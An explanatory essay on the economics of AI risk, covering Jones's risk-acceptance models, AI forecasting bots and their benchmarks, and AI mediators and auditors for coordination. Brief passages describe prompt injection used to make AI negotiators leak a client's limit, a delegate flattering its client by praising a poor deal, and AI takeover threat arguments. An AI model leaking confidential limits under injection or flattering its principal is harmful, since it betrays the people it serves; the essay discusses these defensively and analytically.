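With log utility, consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, for v to rise by 4. At 10% a year, this takes 40 years, with a 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%, chance of extinction along the way. With γ = 2, consumption needs to rise by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years, and the society accepts a total risk of 4%. With γ = 3, the society stops using the AI after 2.4 years and accepts a 2% risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ falls to 5, already below 6, so the society shouldn't use the AI at all, whatever the value of γ. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2%, so the useful result is how much the answer changes between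 them.

Poorer people should accept more risk for the same growth. With γ = 2, a person who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption, and would accept a risk of up to 4% a year for 10% growth. The average American would accept up to about 1.7%.

Jones then adds the possibility that AI reduces ordinary mortality. The whole risk now comes when society adopts the AI. Without the AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The table shows the highest one-off risk worth accepting.

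| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Unlimited consumption at once | Unlimited consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk, because consumption can provide only so much welfare. The model sets no such limit on the welfare from longer lives. Jones in effect discounts future life by 2% a year, 1 point of which is for the chance of dying. Halving mortality lowers the rate to 1.5%, which makes the rest of a life worth a third more. That gain is worth the risk if the chance of survival is above 3/4, so longer lives alone justify a risk of up to 25%.

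Among tools with direct benefits, those that save lives compete with risk reduction on nearly equal terms, but those that make people richer compete well only if the people are poor or γ is close to 1. Jones finds the results for log utility (γ = 1) unappealing, since they imply that unlimited consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, and most of the economics he draws on uses a higher γ.

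When Jones gives the future more weight, the acceptable risk falls from 7% to 3% with γ = 2, unlimited consumption and no change in mortality, as one would expect. More surprisingly, it rises from 30% to 91% if mortality halves. In that case, the combined discount rate is 0.05% a year with the AI and 0.55% without it, so the future is worth about eleven times as much with the AI.

That result assumes the choice is between using the AI now and never having it. If medicine would halve mortality anyway a few decades later, most of the benefit of using the AI now disappears. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until safety work has lowered the risk. Houlden (2024) extends the paper in a forum post by adding growth without AI and safety progress during a pause. After an error in the code was fixed in August 2025, a pause turned out to be optimal in some cases.

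### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and considers how much people should spend to make it less dangerous. He starts with COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's GDP to reduce a mortality risk of around 0.3%. This suggests that people will pay a lot to avoid a risk of that size, though Jones doesn't claim that it was the right amount. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's US GDP per person, about $85,000.

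Spending only helps if it reduces the risk, so his formula includes its effectiveness:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, δ is the risk, and V is the value of the rest of a person's life, in years of consumption. The remaining term, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 for η, 1% for δ and 180 for V, which gives 1.8% of GDP. This counts only people alive today. If future generations matter too, their welfare adds to V, which raises the amount.

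In a more detailed version, Jones assumes that half of a 1% risk is avoidable and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. He finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 8.3% if the starting risk is 0.5%. Klement, in *Preventing the Terminator scenario*, reports that Jones's figure is 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is avoidable, and 29.5% if people also value the lives of their descendants. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said he couldn't name the exact number.

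The larger figures seem inconsistent. Ten years of spending at 15.8% costs about 1.6 years of GDP, but by Jones's values, removing all the avoidable risk is worth only about 0.6 years of GDP. The programme would therefore cost more than twice as much as it could be worth. Jones appears to count ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year when calculating what people give up.

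If that reading is right, the rough estimate of 1.8% should be about 0.2%, which is still around $50 billion a year for the United States. The detailed version would no longer justify any spending under his main assumptions, because spending a year of GDP would produce a risk reduction worth only 0.3 years of GDP. Spending would then be justified only if the first few billion dollars did much more good per dollar than he assumes. That is plausible while so few researchers work on catastrophic AI risk, but it depends on how well particular projects work, not on the value of a life.

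### Making the future better if humanity survives

Every calculation so far treats the quality of the future as fixed, or as something that improves with income and health. In *Better Futures*, a 2025 series of Forethought essays, MacAskill describes the expected value of the future as the chance that humanity survives multiplied by how good the future is if it does. A funder can therefore raise the expected value by improving the quality of that future, as well as by making survival more likely.

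MacAskill gives an illustration in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving but, if it survives, the future would be only 10% as good as it could be. The expected value is 8% of the maximum (0.8 × 0.1). Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the future as good as possible, with the chance of survival unchanged, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

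That comparison depends mostly on the 10% figure, which is a guess. MacAskill thinks a very good future is a narrow target, because a society can be rich, peaceful and free of disease and still lose most of the possible value through one moral mistake, such as mistreating an enormous number of animals or digital minds. People who think any free and prosperous society is nearly as good as possible would put the figure at perhaps 90%. With an 80% chance of survival, making survival certain would then gain 18 points, while perfecting the future would gain only 8.

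More room for improvement doesn't mean that a dollar achieves more. Extinction is permanent, so preventing it is sure to make a lasting difference, at least until the next danger. A better constitution or a wiser public debate may be gone in fifty years. MacAskill answers that advanced AI could make some choices unusually durable, such as who controls the most powerful systems and what values their developers give them. If so, a small influence on those choices could last a very long time, but so could the harm from a mistake.

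The value of improving either factor also depends on the other. If the future would be 90% as good as possible, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth nine times as much as it would be if the future were 10% as good. If the future would contain more suffering than happiness, raising the chance of survival would do harm.

This changes where some of the tools rank. A cancer-screening model that arrives a year early does a lot of good for today's patients but hardly affects how good the world is in a thousand years. Protection against an engineered virus mostly raises the chance of survival. Tools for ethical deliberation are hard to justify by the number of catastrophes they prevent, but the case for them is stronger if the main danger is that humanity survives and makes poor use of its future.

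## What forecasting tools do for each goal

Whether project A looked better than project B depended on a probability that nobody could measure. One forecasting system can produce probabilities for floods, drug trials and wars, so people with either goal have a reason to want it. But a forecast helps only if someone acts differently because of it.

### From a question to a probability

An AI forecasting system, or "bot", is usually a general-purpose language model with scaffolding around it. It starts from a question precise enough that everyone can later agree on the answer. "Will colds become rarer?" is too vague. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander asked a bot from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The bot took five minutes, cost $8, and gave a 7%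 chance, citing 212 sources. Its reasons included the more than 200 viruses that cause colds and the cost of fitting air-cleaning equipment to existing buildings. A bot from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record) said 5% to 10%, though all three could be wrong for the same reason.

Next, the bot looks for evidence. Cassi AI's bot breaks the question into smaller ones, writes search queries and filters out results that are irrelevant or old. According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Preseen's bot read Amharic election results from Ethiopia for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another.

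The model then makes an estimate. The forecasting platform Metaculus, which runs its own simple bots, gives each model the question, the rules for settling it, a news summary and the date. The model must write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one way each answer could come about. Metaculus also tells it to put extra weight on the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly.

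Many bots repeat this step several times, often with models from different companies, and take the median. If the models make different mistakes, some of the errors cancel out. But adding more forecasts helps only up to a point. In a spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus compared bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, using a score on which 0 is a tie. The best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Much larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots.

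Some developers then adjust the result to improve its calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. If they happen 80% of the time, a developer can raise those forecasts. In *Strategy advice from AI forecasting bot makers spring 2026*, one developer describes giving up such fixed adjustments because they seemed to do more harm than good. The same developer's worst miss happened because nobody had told the bot that a question about something happening "before" a certain date referred only to the future.

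A common way to grade a forecast once the outcome is known is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A bot that gives a flood an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the flood comes and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Forecasters also get their best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance of the flood is 80%, a forecast of 80% scores 0.16 on average (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64), while a forecast of 100% averages 0.20, which is worse.

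### How accurate the systems are

The fairest tests use questions whose answers nobody knows yet. *AI forecasting in 2026* criticises an earlier claim that a bot had matched superforecasters, with a Brier score of 0.108 against their 0.111. The developers had tested the bot on questions that were already settled, so its web searches could find the answers.

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids this problem by asking only about the future. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed. Bots from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, which doesn't prove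 they are equally accurate, only that the remaining differences could easily be due to chance.

ForecastBench has two kinds of question. Software generates the first kind from data such as share prices and counts of violent incidents. These questions suit AI because much of the work is looking up past rates. The second kind comes from prediction platforms and often concerns one-off events. Cassi's bot ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the second kind too, which no AI system had done before.

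Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the bots are being compared with human forecasts made two years earlier, in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the objection is sound. The Forecasting Research Institute accepts that the comparison gets less reliable over time and planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

Dominus (2026) makes a different objection in *The Copier Line*. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on questions from prediction markets. By 11 August, 442 of the forecasters with enough results to test had scored worse than they would have by copying that price, and none had reliably beaten it.

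Results from contests against people agree with those from ForecastBench. On 5 September 2026, a bot won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other bots came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot in less than 150 hours, and it beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million. However, the human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best forecasters.

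*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a more careful comparison, in which a team of ten professionals forecast against the ten best bots.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
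| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In summer 2026, four of the ten professional forecasters individually beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. On questions that settle within a few months, the best bots and the best people are now about equally accurate.

Forecasting bots may not become much more accurate than people. Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton computer scientists who favour resilience, have predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because so much of what happens depends on chance. These results don't yet contradict their prediction.

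AI has already made forecasts cheaper. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week. A health ministry could buy 10,000 AI forecasts at $8 each for $80,000.

### What the tests leave out

These tests show very little about how well bots forecast rare disasters. Suppose the true chance of a disaster this year is 0.1% and a bot forecasts 1%. On average, this tenfold error worsens its Brier score by (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the superforecasters' lead over the best models was 0.017, about 200 times as much. A bot could therefore rank first on the leaderboard and still make the kind of error that reversed the ranking of projects A and B.

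Waiting for results also does little to show how well a bot forecasts rare disasters. If a bot correctly gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, there is still a 37% chance that none of them happens, so seeing none wouldn't show that its forecasts were too high. Favouring the status quo also improves a bot's score on most questions but makes it slower to expect something that has never happened before.

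Long horizons are hard to test for the same reason. The Metaculus Cup covers four months. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* finds only one encouraging study of forecasts over 25 years, and its forecasters were human. Yann Riviere, who works for the forecasting startup Mantic, thinks people still have an edge over AI on forecasts spanning years, but good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to check.

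A forecasting tournament tests answers to questions that somebody has already thought of. A health ministry that asks every month about influenza may never ask about a new coronavirus. Mantic's co-founder, Toby Shevlane, says the most advanced models can write their own questions about the future. That could help, but tournament accuracy scores don't show whether a bot asked the right questions.

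Officials usually want to know what would happen if they took a particular action. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions like these in about 2025, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead officials, because the condition may not cause the outcome. For example, a recession might help the opposition win an election and then continue after it. Forecasters would be right to expect a weak economy if the opposition wins, even though its victory wouldn't have caused the weakness. The institute is studying the difference between predicting an outcome and identifying its cause in Freeciv, a strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

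AI progress has been unusually hard to forecast. Astral Codex Ten reports that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would that year solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a famous set of mathematical challenges. Some experts see these misses as one large error that affected many related questions, and expect future forecasts to do better. Until they do, a funder should be wary of using a bot's estimate of AI progress to decide how urgent a defence is.

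Alexander ran into this problem when he asked two bots about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave 1% and 2.2%. He was working with people who had put a lot of money and effort into such a treaty, and he decided that the question was outside what the bots were good at. He admits that this conclusion was convenient for him, but it may be right. Either way, someone deciding whether to fund a treaty-verification tool needs a conditional forecast of how much the tool would raise the chance of a treaty.

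### Weather forecasts

Weather forecasting avoids most of these problems because meteorologists can check thousands of forecasts every day. It is also the clearest case where better prediction already improves people's lives and protects them from disasters.

A traditional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. This takes a supercomputer. An AI model such as Google DeepMind's GraphCast learns from about 40 years of records to predict the weather six hours ahead, then repeats that step to forecast further. In 2023, DeepMind reported that GraphCast had beaten the leading European physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures, up to ten days ahead. Each GraphCast forecast took less than a minute on one machine. But GraphCast depended on physics-based models for its training records and its estimate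 of the current weather.

Forecasters can't predict day-to-day weather more than about 15 days ahead, but they can predict some seasonal changes earlier. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to about 38 million farmers, up to four weeks in advance. The date matters because seedlings can die if a farmer sows at the first rain and a dry spell follows. That year the monsoon began early and then stalled for about three weeks, as the forecasts had predicted.

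Sending forecasts to 38 million phones doesn't necessarily raise the incomes of the people who receive them. The best evidence that farmers use such forecasts comes from an earlier trial in 250 villages in Telangana, India, run by the economist Fiona Burlig and her colleagues. Farmers planted less land if the forecast was for a later monsoon than they had expected, and spent more on their crops if it was for an earlier one.

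Accurate weather forecasts also save lives. The economists Jeffrey Shrader, Laura Bakkensen and Derek Lemoine compared American death records with temperature forecasts and found that more people died when the weather turned out more extreme than predicted. They estimated that making the forecasts 50% more accurate would save about 2,200 lives a year in the United States. This benefit depends on far fewer guesses than project A's. But storms and heatwaves don't threaten human survival, so weather forecasting serves both goals only if catastrophic risk includes smaller catastrophes.

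### Pandemics, wars and AI accidents

Forty years of weather records contain about 58,000 six-hour steps, each covering the whole planet, but the past century had only a handful of severe pandemics and no nuclear war between great powers. The record of AI accidents is even shorter, and AI systems change so quickly that last year's incidents may be a poor guide to next year's.

Developers can get more feedback by asking about smaller events. The 2026 Metaculus Cup included a question on whether a hantavirus outbreak linked to a ship, the MV Hondius, would affect at least five people who hadn't been passengers. Forecasts like that can help officials respond to a current outbreak. After a few hundred such questions, officials would also know how far to trust a forecasting bot on ordinary outbreaks. They would know much less about how it would handle a virus engineered to spread, because such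 a virus might not behave like any on record.

The same approach works to some extent for wars. Researchers can test forecasts of local violence every month, but a bot that predicts border clashes well may still misjudge a nuclear crisis that depends on what two leaders say to each other. For AI accidents, a company could have bots forecast how often its systems will break a rule in the next round of testing, and it would learn the answer within weeks.

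The bots' speed and range of languages should carry over to catastrophic risks better than their accuracy. A system that reads local news and hospital notices in dozens of languages can detect an unusual cluster of illness without accurately estimating the probability of a pandemic.

### From a warning to a decision

On 31 December 2019, the Canadian company BlueDot, whose software scans news reports for signs of disease, warned its customers about unusual pneumonia cases in Wuhan. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency, its highest formal alert at the time, on 30 January 2020. Many governments in Europe and the Americas still did little until March, and the independent panel that later reviewed the global response called February a lost month.

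If infections double every four days, a government that acts 12 days earlier faces an eighth as many infections when it starts. An earlier warning doesn't reduce that number unless the government also acts earlier. An AI system that had spotted COVID-19 a week before BlueDot did would have made little difference in a country that waited until March to act.

More accurate forecasts wouldn't necessarily have helped either. A precaution is worthwhile if p × L > C, where p is the probability of the disaster, L is the loss the precaution would prevent and C is its cost. If $1 billion of masks would prevent $50 billion of losses in a pandemic, a government should buy them once the probability is above 2%. Raising the forecast from 5% to 50% shouldn't change that decision, though it might justify closing schools, which costs far more. By the end of January 2020, the chance of a pandemic was surely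 high enough to justify ordering masks and tests.

Officials have reasons to hesitate even when the calculation clearly favors acting. If a government acts on a 2% chance of a disaster, the disaster usually would not have happened anyway. In 1976, the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came, and the politicians responsible got little credit for their caution.

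Alexander says AI forecasts might be easier to act on than human ones, because people already expect precise numbers from machines and a well-known bot could build a public reputation that a panel of anonymous experts can't. But he is pessimistic overall, because governments already adopt policies that hardly any expert supports, and clever people repeat false claims that a chatbot would quickly correct. Telling the Future similarly suggests that working out how to use forecasts may be harder than producing them.

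One practical answer is to decide how to respond before the warning comes. Humanitarian agencies already do this for some floods by agreeing on a trigger in advance and releasing money when the forecast reaches it. A health ministry could do the same for masks and test kits. An AI forecast would suit such a plan because the ministry could afford to update it every day. The ministry would still need to know that the AI was well calibrated at low probabilities, where the tests are weakest.

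### Who pays for forecasts

Hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy AI forecasts, according to one of Preseen's founders in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*. They buy because good forecasts can make a lot of money. Preseen's other founder used AI to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Most of that money came from people on the losing side of the bets. Trading can make market prices more informative, but traders profit by keeping a good forecast secret until they have placed their bets, whereas a warning about a disease is more useful the more people hear it.

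Some demand comes from outside finance. Mantic has worked for the British government, and FutureSearch's co-founder says other customers are interested in using forecasts to decide which medical treatments to fund. Even a modest gain in accuracy could be valuable for such decisions. In the earlier example, a funder spread $100 million over ten health projects, of which three would work. If forecasts raised the share of its money going to successful projects from 30% to 40%, those projects would get another $10 million. One public service, Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), presents forecasts from three AI companies, with their reasoning, alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community.

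80,000 Hours is right that companies have little reason to predict things that don't affect profits. But a bot that improves by trading can also answer a question about an epidemic for a few dollars, so a charity probably has little need to build another one. It would do more good by paying people to write good questions about neglected dangers, test the bots on rare and distant events, and work with the officials who would use the answers.

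### Unforced errors

Lukas Finnveden argues in Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) that most of the risk of an AI takeover comes from "unforced errors". Hardly any powerful people want AI to take over, but he thinks many of them underestimate the danger. His estimate of the probability of a takeover would more than halve if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. He makes a similar argument about extinction, because he strongly suspects that the many powerful people who don't want it could stop the few who do.

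If he is right, even a weak influence on beliefs is worth a lot. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 10% and sound beliefs would cut it to 5%. A forecasting tool that achieved 2% of that reduction would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. That is 100 times the cut in extinction risk from project A, although a takeover might not kill everyone.

The claim is most convincing where nobody gains much by taking the risk. A government that underestimates the danger of engineered viruses may fail to screen orders for DNA. It gets almost nothing in return, so a credible forecast could well change its mind. (Terrorists could also use forecasting tools to plan an attack.)

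This argument is less convincing for AI companies, which compete for a very large prize. Suppose two companies each value winning at 100, coming second at 20 and a catastrophe at 0. If both race or both go slowly, each has an even chance of winning, worth 60 on average before counting the risk. If only one races, it wins. There is a 20% risk of catastrophe if either company races, and none if both go slowly. If its rival goes slowly, a company gets 80 by racing and 60 by going slowly. If its rival races, it gets 48 by racing and 16 by going slowly. Each company therefore races, and both get 48 instead of the 60 they would get if both went slowly. A better forecast wouldn't help, because the companies in this example already know the risk exactly.

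If the risk is 50%, racing against a slow rival is worth only 50, so each company would rather go slowly as long as it trusts the other to do the same. In this example, companies start to prefer going slowly when the risk passes 40%. A forecast can stop the race if it raises both companies' risk estimates above 40%, but not if it only raises them from 5% to 20%.

Leaders respond to evidence to some extent, as Amodei did when he called for companies to slow down. Better forecasts might have brought him to that view sooner, but they might also have delayed him, since forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. An executive who trusted a forecasting bot because of its record on elections and oil prices could have become less worried.

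## What coordination tools do for each goal

In the last example, both AI companies knew the risk exactly and raced anyway. They would have done better under an enforceable agreement to go slowly. Coordination tools are mostly meant for far more ordinary cases, such as house sales, wage disputes and unpaid invoices, so they matter for general welfare as well as for catastrophic risk.

### Why agreements fail

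In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why leaders who know that war harms both sides fight instead of settling. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100 to each of them. Each has an even chance of winning a war and would lose 15 by fighting, so a war is worth 35 to each on average. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than 35. Fearon showed that a range of such deals exists under very broad conditions, so anyone explaining a war has to say what kept the leaders from finding one.

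Fearon found two convincing answers. One is that leaders have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. If one country has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 80%, a war is worth 65 to it and it will refuse an even split. But its leaders can't convince the other side by saying so, because leaders without the weapon would make the same claim to get a better deal. If they reveal the weapon, the other side may find a defence against it. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's army, and a historian Fearon quotes suggests that Japanese secrecy may have been one reason.

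The other answer is that a country may be unable to make a believable promise. Suppose that in ten years the rival will have a 90% chance of winning. It will then be able to demand at least 75, leaving the other country 25 or less. The rival can promise today never to use its advantage, but nothing will force it to keep its word. The declining country may therefore prefer to fight now, while a war is still worth 35 to it.

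The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies both answers to superintelligence and argues that they, especially the second, create a significant risk of a pre-emptive war shortly before one country develops it. A country that expects to fall permanently behind within a year or two has even more reason to strike first than one that expects a slow decline.

### How an AI mediator could find a deal

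Hidden information blocks ordinary sales too. Suppose a seller would accept 40 for a machine and a buyer would pay 60. A sale would create a surplus of 20 for them to share. But the seller claims she can't go below 55, the buyer claims he can't go above 45, and no sale happens.

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (2026) adds a neutral mediator to the AI delegates that Vaintrob described. The mediator is another AI system that can receive private information without passing it on. It searches for a deal that both sides would like, and each delegate takes the proposal back to its client and explains how hard it would be to get more. In this example, the mediator learns that the limits are 40 and 60 and proposes 50. Each side gains 10, so together they recover the whole surplus of 20, and neither learns the other's limit.

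Forethought admits that nobody can yet make such a system secure enough for high-stakes talks. It also says that a delegate may try to please its client instead of serving the client's real interests, for example by praising a poor deal. Forethought suggests starting with disputes such as office temperature, where a leak or a bad bargain does little harm.

### What no mediator can do

In the example, we assumed that both sides told the mediator the truth. But if the buyer expects the mediator to split the difference, he can claim a limit of 50 and pay only 45. The seller can likewise overstate the lowest price they would accept, and if both sides misreport their limits, the sale may fail again.

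Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no set of rules fully solves this problem. They assumed that each side knows only its own limit, that a sale may or may not be worthwhile, that either side can refuse to take part, and that no outsider adds money. Under those conditions, some worthwhile sales will always fail, however clever the mediator is.

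This is because rewarding both sides for honesty can take more money than the sale creates. One way to get the buyer to report his limit truthfully is to charge him only the seller's limit of 40, so that misreporting gains him nothing. To get the seller to report hers truthfully, the mediator can pay her the buyer's limit of 60. Each of them then gains 20, or 40 in total, but the sale creates only 20, so the mediator would have to pay the other 20.

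Myerson and Satterthwaite also worked out the best possible rules for a simple case in which each side's limit is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. Under those rules, a sale happens only if the buyer's limit is at least 25 above the seller's. Our pair's limits are only 20 apart, so they would not trade. In one bargaining game that achieves this result, both sides name a price at the same time, and if the bid is higher than the asking price, they trade at the midpoint. Our seller's best strategy is to ask for 51.7 and our buyer's is to bid 48.3, so the sale fails.

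The best rules miss about 44% of worthwhile sales in this case, but those are the least valuable ones, so people still get about 84% of the possible gains. Fixing the price at 50 and letting both sides take it or leave it is much simpler and also does fairly well. Our pair will trade at that price, and neither has a reason to lie. Across all pairs, it captures 75% of the possible gains, because it misses sales such as one between a seller at 10 and a buyer at 45. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that the loss is at most half of the possible gains if the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value.

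The theorem also depends on its assumption about how people value money and goods. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, changed that assumption and found cases in which every worthwhile sale can happen. AI might weaken a different assumption, that the mediator knows only what the two sides choose to report. If the buyer let an AI mediator read his internal budget, the mediator could check his claim about what he can pay. He might refuse, but that would suggest he could pay more than he claims.

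### Confidential mediation in theory and in the laboratory

Nobody can force enemies to accept the result of mediation. *Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) found that a mediator can still make war less likely, even without money, inside information or any power to enforce a deal. A weak country is more willing to admit its weakness to a mediator who will keep the secret than to its enemy. The mediator can then sometimes propose an equal split without telling the strong country that its opponent is weak. But the mediator must also be willing to walk out when both sides claim to be strong. Otherwise, weak countries would claim to be strong too.

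The benefit depends on what countries hide. Hörner and colleagues assumed that countries hide how strong they are. They note that other researchers found no advantage over direct talks when what's hidden is how much a war would cost each country.

*Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) tested the theory with a computer as the mediator. In 12 sessions of 12 people, mostly students, pairs of players had 100 points to divide, and each player was secretly strong or weak. If they failed to agree, they fought, which left only 70 points. A strong player took all 70 from a weak one, while two players of equal strength got 35 each.

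When strong and weak players were equally common, the computer followed these rules:

| What the players told the computer | What the computer did |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposed 50 each |
| One strong, one weak | Proposed 70 for the strong player and 30 for the weak one five times in eight, and otherwise 50 each |
| Both strong | Proposed 50 each half the time, and otherwise walked out |

If everyone is honest and accepts the proposals, a weak player averages 43.75 points and would get the same by claiming to be strong. A strong player offered 50 points would also average 50 by fighting. Nobody gains by lying or rejecting a proposal, and peace should follow 87.5% of the time.

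Weak players admitted their weakness 31% of the time when talking directly to their opponents and 57% of the time when talking to the computer. In sessions with fewer strong players, the share rose from 30% to 64%. But peace was no more common with the computer.

The balance was too delicate to survive even a few weak players claiming to be strong. When they do, a strong player who is offered 50 is slightly more likely to be facing a weak opponent, and so does better by fighting than by accepting. A smarter mediator wouldn't fix this, because the computer mediator was already following the best rules in theory. A mediator that could check the players' strength might do much better.

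### What AI systems have done so far

The best-known experiment with an AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and his colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024. People in small groups wrote their views on political questions in Britain. A language model drafted several statements that might represent the whole group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system showed the group the statement with the best predicted ranking overall, the members criticised it, and the system wrote a new version.

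Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56% of the time, and agreement within the groups rose by about 8 percentage points. The gains were modest, and the human mediators were randomly chosen participants, not professionals. The groups also had little reason to bluff, because nobody stood to lose money or territory. The experiment therefore shows that AI can summarise a disagreement well enough to help people narrow it, but not that it can get rivals to reveal what they would really accept. Forethought is fairly confident about this kind of facilitation, partly because language models have improved so much since 2024.

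Tests of AI negotiators have included more conflict. *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024) introduced NegotiationArena, in which language models bargained with each other over prices and resources. A model that pretended to be desperate got about 20% more from GPT-4, a leading model at the time. Newer models may be harder to fool, but a model that falls for this tactic is a poor choice to negotiate for someone buying a house.

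*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a much larger competition. Entrants wrote and refined instructions for AI negotiators, which then took part in about 120,000 negotiations across several scenarios. Traits that help human negotiators also helped the AI ones. Warm agents tended to do well overall, dominant agents were good at claiming a larger share, and planning helped. Some entrants also tried prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into a message so that the other side's AI follows them. Such an attack could make a delegate reveal its client's real limit, so keeping the limit confidential requires security against attacks as well as a delegate that tries to keep it secret.

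The competition doesn't show that AI negotiators find more deals than people would, because both sides of each negotiation were AI. If everyone's delegate gets better at claiming value, the extra skill may cancel out, leaving total gains unchanged.

### Making a deal hold

Even a good deal does little if one side can break it in secret. To address this, Forethought proposes a confidential AI auditor. Two organisations hire it together and agree on the questions it should answer, such as whether one of them has trained a model above a certain size. The auditor reads that organisation's internal data and asks for anything important that seems to be missing. It then reports its conclusions to both sides, along with how confident it is that nobody misled it or withheld data. The data is then deleted from the auditor's servers.

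The example of the racing companies shows how good the auditor has to be. A company gets 60 if both go slowly, 80 if it alone races, and 48 if both race. If both agree to go slowly but one cheats, the cheat gets 80 if nobody notices, and 48 if the auditor catches it early enough for the other to start racing and catch up. Cheating is therefore not worthwhile if the chance of being caught is above 62.5%. The auditor can miss some cheating, but it has to report what it finds before the cheat has won.

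False alarms may be the harder problem. Suppose the auditor reports on both companies every month and wrongly accuses an honest one 2% of the time. Over two years, it has a 62% chance of making at least one false accusation. If the other company responds by racing, the agreement collapses even though nobody broke it. The companies could ask for a second audit before they react, but that gives a real cheat more time.

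An auditor that reads only what a company gives it can also miss a secret data centre or accept convincing fake records. Forethought therefore suggests building prototypes that try to tell a real company's data from fake data. It also wants researchers to find ways to prove which program is running on a computer, so that neither side has to trust whoever supplied the auditor. It considers this technology harder than most of the others it describes, because the most useful versions must be very reliable. It guesses that early uses will be legal audits, financial audits and supply-chain checks, where mistakes would be costly but not catastrophic.

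Verification helps most when the risk comes from promises nobody can trust. It helps less when the danger lies in the future, because an auditor can show that a country that is gaining power is keeping an agreement today but can't guarantee that it still will in ten years.

### Cheaper disputes and better oversight

Coordination tools could improve general welfare even without preventing a war, by making ordinary disputes cheaper to settle. Suppose a small firm is owed $3,000 and would have to spend $4,000 to recover it. Customers who know the firm won't pursue the debt can leave their bills unpaid, so the firm may refuse to supply new customers on credit. If an AI arbitrator could settle the dispute for $50, the firm could safely sell to more customers on credit, and most of the benefit would come from sales that never led to a dispute.

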